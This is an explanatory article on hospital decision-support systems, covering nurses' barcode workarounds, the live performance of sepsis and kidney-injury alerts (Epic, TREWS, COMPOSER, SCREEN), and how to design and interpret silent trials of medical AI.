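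None of this is seriously disputed, and Vaught admitted several errors. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and the sentence was three years of supervised probation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught’s bid to reinstate nursing license*. The state nursing board had already revoked Vaught's licence, and the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld that decision in *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing*.

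Prosecutors called Vaught's use of the override reckless. Vaught testified that overrides were common at Vanderbilt, that a 2017 upgrade to the electronic health record was causing long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to avoid the delays. A Vanderbilt doctor told the nursing board that there were no systemic problems with dispensing at the time, but later wrote the criminal court judge a letter that seemed to contradict this, according to WKYU (2023). The courts declined to send the letter to the board, so the board never considered it.

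The timeline suggests that this order was not delayed. According to the cabinet's own report, a pharmacist had verified it ten minutes before the override. But if Vaught's account of the preceding months is right, nurses had learned to override during a long run of delays, and they would probably keep doing so even when an order arrived on time. The record upgrade could therefore have contributed to the death without delaying the sedative, though the evidence doesn't establish whether it did.

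### Why a short pilot can miss workarounds

A pilot lasting a few months may end before such habits form. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers by how long after go-live their data were collected. Workarounds rarely appeared in the early studies and stood out as a theme only in those from more than five years after go-live. Reports of delayed care and new errors caused by the system stood out only in the studies from months 7 to 12.

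These results don't show that workarounds take five years to develop, because Newton and colleagues compared different systems at different hospitals rather than following the same staff over time. Only ten of their 70 sets of results came from beyond five years, while 33 came from the first six months. Koppel and colleagues found nurses working round barcode systems in 15 ways, although all the systems were less than about four years old when the team collected the override logs. It is safer to conclude that finding no workarounds in a six-month pilot is weak evidence that none will develop later.

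Some causes of workarounds also take time to appear. At one hospital group in the barcode study, staff responded to failing batteries by charging them constantly, which made them fail sooner, and the group eventually replaced every battery. A short pilot with new equipment would have missed this. New staff also arrive without the original training, and Newton and colleagues found almost no research on how they adopt an existing system.

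### How to look for workarounds

Watching people work is the most direct method. An observer can see a barcode on a belt ring, which no log will record. But people behave better when they know what the observer is looking for. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes how researchers at four Dutch hospitals used disguised observation to reduce this problem. A hospital can do something similar by having observers study the whole drug round, as long as it doesn't use what they see to discipline individuals.

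Logs cover far more cases. A hospital can search them for wards with unusually high override rates, reasons that staff enter repeatedly, and cabinet overrides when a pharmacist has already verified the order, as happened at Vanderbilt. Workarounds that produce a valid scan are harder to find because they involve no override, but timestamps can help. If one nurse scans patients in four different rooms within 20 seconds, some of those scans probably did not happen at the bedside.

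Neither method explains why people use workarounds, so hospitals also need staff to report them, including their own. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, mentions a study in which nurses worked around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. Fear of punishment gives nurses a reason to avoid reporting. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices expressed shock at the board's decision to revoke Vaught's licence, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Tennessee Board of Nursing’s unjust decision to revoke nurse’s license*. Vaught skipped basic checks, and hospitals and regulators have to deal with dangerous practice. But Vaught also admitted the errors freely, so other nurses could easily conclude from the punishment that it is safer to keep quiet. Hospitals may keep quiet too. According to UF Health, Vanderbilt never reported the death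 to the state as a serious medical error, and federal regulators learned of it from an anonymous caller in October 2018.

When a hospital finds a workaround, it should usually fix the cause before banning the practice. Koppel and colleagues argue that, with rare exceptions, following the policy should be easier than getting around it. If managers confiscate the copied wristbands while the carts still don't fit through the doors, nurses may stop scanning altogether.

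## How did machine-learning warnings perform once they were live?

Machine-learning warnings have had mixed results. One of the most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases in a large outside test. Other models have better records, but the studies behind them can't fully separate the effect of the model from other differences in care. The best evidence that electronic sepsis warnings save lives comes from a randomized trial of a simple rule without machine learning.

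Developers have concentrated on sepsis because it is common, often deadly and easier to treat early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A warning could therefore save lives if it arrives a few hours before doctors would have noticed the problem, but it only interrupts them if they have already started treatment.

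### From risk score to alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMPOSER, a neural network used in two San Diego emergency departments, works. Every hour, the software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications. The model then scores the patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours, or labels the case indeterminate if the patient is too unlike those in its training data. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of cases. Earlier work had found a positive predictive value of about 20% at that threshold.

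When a score passes the threshold, the software writes it into the record along with the main reasons for it. A nurse who opens the patient's chart then sees an alert. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Any of these answers turns the alert off for 8 or 12 hours.

An accurate score can still be useless if the blood results arrive late, nobody opens the chart, or any other step fails. The San Diego team sent the alert to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor may be looking after 15 to 20 patients at once. At other hospitals, described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and passed their findings to rapid response teams, which treat patients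 who suddenly get worse.

### Which patients had sepsis?

To test a sepsis model, researchers need to know which patients had sepsis and when it began. No single laboratory test shows either, so they usually work it out afterwards from patients' records. Sepsis-3, an international definition, requires signs of failing organs together with suspected infection. Records rarely state when a doctor first suspected an infection, so researchers infer the time from orders for antibiotics and cultures (tests for microbes in blood or other fluids).

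If nobody notices or treats a patient's sepsis, that patient doesn't count as a case, so missing them doesn't lower the model's measured sensitivity. A doctor's response to a live alert can also make the alert look correct. If a patient's organs are failing for some other reason and the doctor responds by ordering cultures and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters. They ran a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of record systems, at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three definitions of sepsis.

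| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms. The model had its highest AUC under SEP-1, but its positive predictive value was lower than under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many visits met the SEP-1 definition. A vendor and a critic using different definitions could both report correct figures for the same model that appear to contradict each other.

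### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

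Most of the sepsis patients whom the model caught received timely antibiotics anyway. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and only 183 of these involved a sepsis patient who did not receive timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It also argued that their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It described the 183 patients as people who might otherwise have been missed.

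Epic is right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alert. But a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Part of the dispute was about definitions. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be useful.

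In a later test that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests, the model was no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection. Such a model can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

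Even so, the first version may have helped some patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on it. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved. Boussina and colleagues mention better evidence from a small randomized project at one hospital, where patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days when the model's alerts were in use. Those alerts went to pharmacists as well as clinicians.

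### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran unseen in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

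The new version also depends less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a bigger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the lactate order.

False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss far too many patients. The Michigan researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases. Those patients met the definition in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model's scores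 are unreliable that early.

The usual way of counting false alarms also understates the burden on staff. Researchers typically take a patient's highest score and check whether that patient developed sepsis. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares counting by patient with counting by prediction, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counted by patient, there were six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

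Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later alert just before sepsis began. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, since a clinician who saw the first alert may already be watching the patient. The Boston hospitals had also not tuned the model to their own patients. Still, a hospital that plans to mute repeat alerts should test the model with muting on.

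By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new version's alerts helped patients.

### TREWS and the problem with prompt answers

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, has a much better reputation. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used it. The main result, as reported in the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, was that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among other patients (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%.

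All of these patients were at hospitals that used TREWS. The study compared those whose clinicians answered the alert promptly with those whose clinicians didn't, so it can't show how many would have died without the system. Prompt answers may also reflect better care overall. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a team that takes more than three hours to answer an alert may be small or overwhelmed. Either problem could harm the patient with or without an alert.

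In this invented example, the alert has no effect. Patients are more likely to die on busy shifts, and staff on those shifts answer fewer alerts promptly.

| Shift | Patients | Risk of death | Prompt answers | Deaths after prompt answers | Deaths among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1,000 | 10% | 800 | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 |
| Busy | 1,000 | 16% | 400 | 64 of 400 | 96 of 600 |
| Both | 2,000 | 13% | 1,200 | 144 of 1,200 (12.0%) | 116 of 800 (14.5%) |

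Patients whose alerts were answered promptly are 17% less likely to die, even though the alert prevented no deaths. The TREWS study found nearly the same reduction.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many differences as they could, which should remove some of this bias. But they couldn't adjust for things the record doesn't capture, such as how busy the staff were that night. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of a prompt answer if staff answer fastest for the patients who look sickest.

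One of the COMPOSER results has the same weakness. For a typical 80-year-old man, Boussina and colleagues estimated a wait for antibiotics of 7.7 hours if the nurse notified a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses presumably called doctors about the patients who looked infected, who would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

### COMPOSER before and after go-live

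The main COMPOSER analysis avoids this problem by including every sepsis patient, whatever the nurse did. After a silent trial, the alerts went live in December 2022. In-hospital mortality among sepsis patients was 10.3% in the 705 days before go-live and 9.5% in the 145 days after.

Boussina and colleagues report a larger fall in mortality, of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Their statistical model, which adjusted for the season, patients' other illnesses and similar factors, estimated that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. Among the 1,152 patients treated after the system went live, the raw difference amounts to about nine fewer deaths and the adjusted difference to 22.

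Some adjustment for season is reasonable because the alerts ran mostly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the researchers had less than two years of earlier data, all from the pandemic, so they had little basis for estimating a normal winter. They also had no comparison group, and the hospitals trained nurses on sepsis as part of the launch.

The number of recorded sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alert led staff to find milder cases, that alone would have lowered mortality. But patients had similar organ failure scores in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation.

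Nurses received an average of only 1.65 alerts each per month and left about 6% unanswered. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients, but did not change significantly at the other, a specialist academic hospital.

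### SCREEN, a randomized trial of a simple rule

The SCREEN trial, published in 2025, covered about 60,000 adults on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The software notified the nurse and the doctor, and the hospitals trained ward staff to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

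The alerts ran on every ward from the start, but staff could not see them at first. Every two months, the researchers made them visible on five more wards, in random order (*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*). After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

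Besides being randomized, SCREEN has a big advantage over the TREWS and COMPOSER studies because it counted deaths among all ward patients. Its result therefore doesn't depend on who received a diagnosis of sepsis.

The benefit may still be small in absolute terms, which is one of the complaints in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality*. If 30 of every 1,000 ward patients would otherwise die in hospital, a 15% reduction would save four or five of them. That would be a very good result for a simple rule, but readers could easily imagine a larger benefit from the relative figure. The trial's main outcome also excluded deaths after discharge.

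More wards had visible alerts as the trial went on, so the analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed between 2019 and 2021. This included the COVID-19 pandemic, when some of the wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients.

The alerts may also have caused some harm. Patients on wards with visible alerts needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure and had fewer multidrug-resistant bacteria. But they had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

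### The kidney-injury alert

An alert can be accurate and reach the right people but still fail to help. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up that alerted clinicians when a patient's creatinine had risen enough to indicate a sudden loss of kidney function. Like SCREEN's alert, it followed a fixed rule. They randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

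Patients did no better with alerts than without them. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since they ordered slightly more fluids and tests.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without (relative risk 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

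There are good reasons to take the deaths seriously. The researchers had added a comparison between hospitals to their plan before the alerts started at the sites where harm later appeared. The 8.6% mortality without alerts also matched the rate at those two hospitals over the previous two years, so mortality in the comparison group was not unusually low.

But the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals, which doesn't depend on any grouping, was borderline (P = 0.05). The finding is based on 92 deaths, and adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk to 1.58. The researchers also looked for a mechanism, including extra fluids, drug exposure and the burden of other alerts, and found none.

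Wilson and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis and warn against blaming non-teaching status itself. The trial doesn't establish that alerts kill patients at small hospitals, but the possibility is serious enough that anyone testing an alert should count deaths separately at each site. The safety board reviewed the results four times during the trial but never broke them down by hospital.

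### The current balance of evidence

Randomized trials suggest that sepsis alerts have a modest benefit, but most of the evidence comes from SCREEN. Seven earlier trials, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total, had a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). This estimate is close to SCREEN's, but the interval is also compatible with no benefit or some harm. Four of the seven trials reported time to antibiotics, which was only about five minutes shorter on average with alerts.

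There is less evidence for machine learning in particular. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies examined results in practice, not just accuracy. In one, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the others. This result measures how quickly patients were treated and doesn't show that fewer died.

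Research on kidney alerts is a reason not to rely too heavily on the TREWS and COMPOSER results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* covers ten non-randomized studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, and three randomized trials with less favourable results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found no reduction in mortality, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

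Developers keep changing the models. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes the San Diego group's addition of a language model to COMPOSER to help with uncertain cases. The 2024 results are for the version without the language model.

### Why did some warnings help more than others?

Differences in accuracy explain only part of the pattern. Epic's first version had little to offer doctors because it mostly reflected what they already suspected. But SCREEN's three-sign rule, which is much cruder than any of the machine-learning models, has the best evidence of saving lives.

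What staff can do after an alert probably matters more, and it is the most plausible reason the two trials had different results. Sepsis has treatments that work better when they start early, and the hospitals in SCREEN trained staff to respond. Most sudden kidney injury has no comparable treatment, and the alert that Wilson and colleagues tested gave no patient-specific advice.

The threshold and the choice of recipient determine how much work an alert creates. Nurses using COMPOSER received fewer than two alerts a month. In the kidney trial, the alert went to a median of seven clinicians per patient and reappeared each time a clinician opened the chart, until that clinician agreed or disagreed with it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It also credits much of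 TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. That may be right, but TREWS and the Epic model also differ in their training data, sepsis definitions and hospital support.

The evidence on staffing is the weakest. COMPOSER's two sites had different results with the same model and alert, and so did the hospitals in the kidney trial. Patients may benefit more where doctors had been missing more cases, and less where nobody is free to respond, but none of these studies tested either idea. A trial could test the effect of staffing by sending one model's alerts directly to ward staff at some hospitals and through a dedicated nurse at others.

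## What can a silent trial show, and what can it not?

A silent trial can show whether a system works on a hospital's own patients and data before anyone relies on it. Hospitals need this because results from elsewhere may not apply to them, as the different thresholds for Epic's sepsis model showed. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output or whether patients will benefit.

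### Running one, step by step

The team starts by connecting the software to the live record system, which often exposes faults. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a system that predicts which ward patients at a Toronto hospital will die or need intensive care. During its silent period, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so the developers had to rescale the results. They also had trouble with the database connections that supplied medication data and nurses' notes, so they dropped both sources. The model did just as well without them.

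Next, the team freezes the model and its threshold so that the results describe one fixed system. In *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life*, clinicians chose in advance a threshold at which three in four flagged patients should be real cases. A team can instead choose the threshold during the first weeks of a silent trial, as long as it measures performance on later patients. The team also needs to test a repaired model on new patients, because its results on the patients who revealed the fault will probably look too good.

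In a silent trial, the software runs without showing its output to anyone treating the patients. This protects patients from untested advice and keeps doctors' responses to the output from influencing the results.

Someone also has to establish what happened to each patient. Deaths and transfers to intensive care are easy to find in the record, but some outcomes aren't there. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial of a model that estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will get worse. Medical trainees who were not responsible for the child's care at the time would scan a code at the bedside and record their own estimate of the risk before seeing the model's. Their judgment is useful because an apparent false alarm may be a real danger that staff noticed and averted.

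The team needs outcomes for unflagged patients too. After the 60-day model went live, its developers collected outcomes only for patients it had flagged, which let them calculate its positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

The team then compares results across groups of patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues, for example, planned to compare results by age group and first language. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for tests on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal, before a system moves to the next stage.

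Finally, the team counts the alerts that staff would have received. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of a hypothetical 20-bed intensive care unit where the software scores every patient six times a day. If 5% of those 120 scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and with a positive predictive value of 20%, about five are useless. If the unit will tolerate only two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be useful, it needs a higher threshold or a better model.

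Duke University Hospital did a similar count before launching its sepsis system, as Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The team ran the system silently for three months and set the threshold by the volume of alerts, allowing up to four an hour. CHARTwatch's developers had chosen a threshold that gave a positive predictive value of 40% on past data. The value was 31% in the silent trial and 27% after go-live, so the silent trial predicted the false alarms staff would face much better than the past data did.

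### The kidney model that flagged every patient

The AUC of the infant kidney model in *The silent trial* fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model, which came from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), uses ultrasound images of a swollen kidney to estimate the chance that the baby will need surgery for a blockage. A reliable estimate could spare some babies tests that involve radiation and catheters.

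On stored images, the model caught 92% of blocked kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on images of 523 kidneys from current patients while the clinic treated those patients as usual. At the threshold the team had set, the model flagged every kidney. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but it cleared none of the unblocked kidneys, which is why sensitivity should never be reported alone.

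The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right. The stored images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side added, so the file format explains almost all of the failure.

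The team then retrained the model on both the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on new data. The AUC was 0.92 with images alone and 0.91 with age and kidney side added. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group the team checked, including groups defined by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code. The share of unblocked kidneys that the model correctly cleared varied much more, but was above 50% in each group.

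The silent phase led to changes in the software and also showed the team what it would need to explain to families. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Others feared that it would replace time with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it.

If the model had gone live first, staff would probably have noticed quickly that it flagged everyone. A fall in sensitivity from 92% to 75% would have been much harder to spot on a busy clinic day, but a silent trial with careful follow-up could have found that too.

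The test also had a weakness. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery, but surgeons differ in when they operate. The surgeons couldn't see the predictions, so the model couldn't influence the decisions used to grade it. But if a surgeon made the wrong decision, the test would count a correct prediction as an error.

### How long should a silent trial last?

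The length depends mainly on how many real cases the team needs. To estimate a sensitivity of about p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the approximate number is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity near 80% with a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 cases. A hospital that admits 200 patients a week, 2% of whom have the condition, sees about four cases a week and needs about 16 weeks. Because cases arrive unevenly, it should allow 18 or 19 weeks to be fairly sure of reaching 62, plus time for outcomes to become known. A margin of 5 points would require 246 cases and more than a year.

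Rarer conditions, smaller hospitals and small groups of patients all lengthen the trial.

| Patients being studied | Cases per week | Weeks to reach 62 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 admissions a week, 2% with the condition | 4 | 16 |
| 50 admissions a week, 2% with the condition | 1 | 62 |
| 200 admissions a week, 0.5% with the condition | 1 | 62 |
| A group making up a tenth of 200 admissions, 2% with the condition | 0.4 | 155 |
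| 200 admissions a week, 0.1% with the condition | 0.2 | 310 |

After 16 weeks, the group in the fourth row would have had about six cases. If the model caught five of them, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. A hospital that finds no difference between groups in such a trial may have had too few cases to detect one.

Events are scarce in real hospitals too. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a live test in which 2,625 patients admitted over three months had only 86 episodes of deterioration. One of the model's two alerts caught 20% of them, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points because there were so few events.

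Other questions take less time to answer. Suppose the system catches 80% of cases and flags 10% of other patients, as in the first sepsis example. In 16 weeks the hospital would collect about 365 hidden alerts, or 23 a week, enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 14% to within 4 percentage points. The SickKids team could have discovered from the first dozen patients that its model flagged everyone.

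A silent period of a few weeks, which is usual for new alerts at the Brigham, can be sensible for a simple rule. Four weeks at four cases a week gives 16 cases, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on sensitivity. That margin is far too wide to measure sensitivity, but four weeks is long enough to catch a rule that fires for the wrong patients.

### What published trials measure and omit

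Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which described silent trials. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUC and positive predictive value. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also focused less on how people would use the system or on involving staff and patients.

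The most serious gap is the failure to check outcomes. The competing definitions of sepsis showed that an AUC is only as reliable as the outcome data used to calculate it. A silent trial that takes outcomes from the record without checking them has the same weakness as a test on past data.

There are no formal guidelines for these trials, but Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, leads CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is developing some. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals lack evidence of how AI systems perform in practice, including how safe and fair they are. They want silent trials to involve patients and to test data security, workflow and fairness as well as accuracy. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial at SickKids the "algorithm graveyard" because it weeds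 out models that don't work in practice.

McCradden would make silent trials mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The problems with the kidney model and Epic's thresholds are good reasons to test locally, since neither would have shown up in another hospital's results. But a small hospital might need more than a year to measure sensitivity on its own, and may not have the staff to run the trial. It would make more sense for small hospitals to pool their cases to estimate sensitivity, and for each to run a shorter trial to check its own connections, file formats and alert counts.

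### The missing human response

Even a perfectly run silent trial leaves out the people who will use the system. Suppose doctors notice 70% of cases unaided, and the model flags 80% in a silent trial. Suppose too that the model flags the same share of the cases doctors notice as of the ones they miss. The share of cases found after go-live then depends on what the doctors do.

| What doctors do after go-live | Cases found |
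|---|---|
| Ignore the alerts | 70% |
| Rely on the alerts and stop looking for other cases | 80% |
| Act on every alert, but notice only half as many of the unflagged cases as before | 87% |
| Act on every alert and look as carefully as before | 94% |

The silent trial would have had the same result in all four situations. Dependence on the alerts may also develop slowly, so a hospital could start in the bottom row of the table and move up over months.

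Only live use could show how often staff would follow the hospital's plan for responding to CHARTwatch's alerts. The plan called for staff to check a patient's vital signs every four hours after a high-risk alert. They did so after about 65% of alerts in the first months, and more than a year later the rate was 74%. The SickKids intensive care protocol is designed to provide some evidence about responses before live use, by recording whether trainees change their estimates after seeing the model's. But those trainees aren't deciding anyone's treatment, and they may respond differently when they are.

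A silent trial can't measure benefit to patients either, because nobody acts on the output. For this reason, *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, separates silent evaluation from studies of changes in decisions and outcomes. The kidney-injury alert that Wilson and colleagues tested used a fixed rule to identify patients, but it did not improve their outcomes.

A silent trial can put a rough upper limit on an alert's benefit by comparing when each hidden flag appeared with when clinicians started treatment. If clinicians had already begun treating 45 of 50 correctly flagged patients when the flag appeared, the alert could have sped up treatment for at most five. A hospital might reasonably stop there. If it continues, hidden output can also provide the comparison group for a live trial, as it did in SCREEN and in a later trial of a language model at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic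 chain.

### Is it wrong to withhold a correct warning?

Some of the hidden warnings will be right, and some patients may come to harm that a visible warning could have prevented. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, notes that silent deployment complicates both informed consent and equipoise, which is the uncertainty about which option is better that normally justifies a trial.

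The best reply is that when the trial begins, the hospital doesn't yet know how many of the warnings it is withholding are correct and how many are false. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, for example, software compared 25,104 past X-rays with the radiologists' reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. After two rounds of review, radiologists confirmed 35 important missed findings, six of them collapsed lungs. That is about 150 discrepancies for each confirmed miss and about 880 for each collapsed lung. Showing all of them to busy doctors could easily have delayed care for other patients.

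This reply gets weaker as the results come in. Once a trial has enough cases to show that the system is accurate and often ahead of clinicians, the hospital learns little by continuing the silent period and delays a possible benefit. The team should therefore fix the number of cases in advance and have the staff and budget ready for the next stage. CHARTwatch's silent period was meant to last four months but ran about six months longer, for the good reason that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's wards and care teams.

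The hospital also has to decide what to do if someone viewing the hidden output sees a patient in immediate danger. In the British chest X-ray evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers anonymized the data and reviewed the output afterwards, so they had little chance to contact anyone. Duke told its clinical leaders to contact the care team if a patient needed immediate action.

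Duke's rule is easier to defend, since a clinician who has confirmed a danger shouldn't keep quiet to protect a study. But it protects patients less than it seems to, because the Duke team reviewed 50 cases after 72 hours, which is too late for many patients with sepsis. Catching every urgent case in time would take reviewers working around the clock, which would turn the trial into a live launch with an extra team between the system and the clinicians. A hospital doesn't have to go that far for an unproven system, but it should decide beforehand who may see the output, when, and whom they should call. It should also record every call, because the alert for a patient rescued this way could otherwise be counted as a false alarm.

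Patients don't usually give individual consent to a silent trial. The SickKids ethics board waived consent for the intensive care study because the risk was minimal and asking every patient was impractical. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when an AI trial uses their data and may affect decisions about care. A fully silent trial doesn't affect care, so the argument doesn't cover it, though it arguably covers a trial with a rule like Duke's. A public notice would take the hospital little effort.

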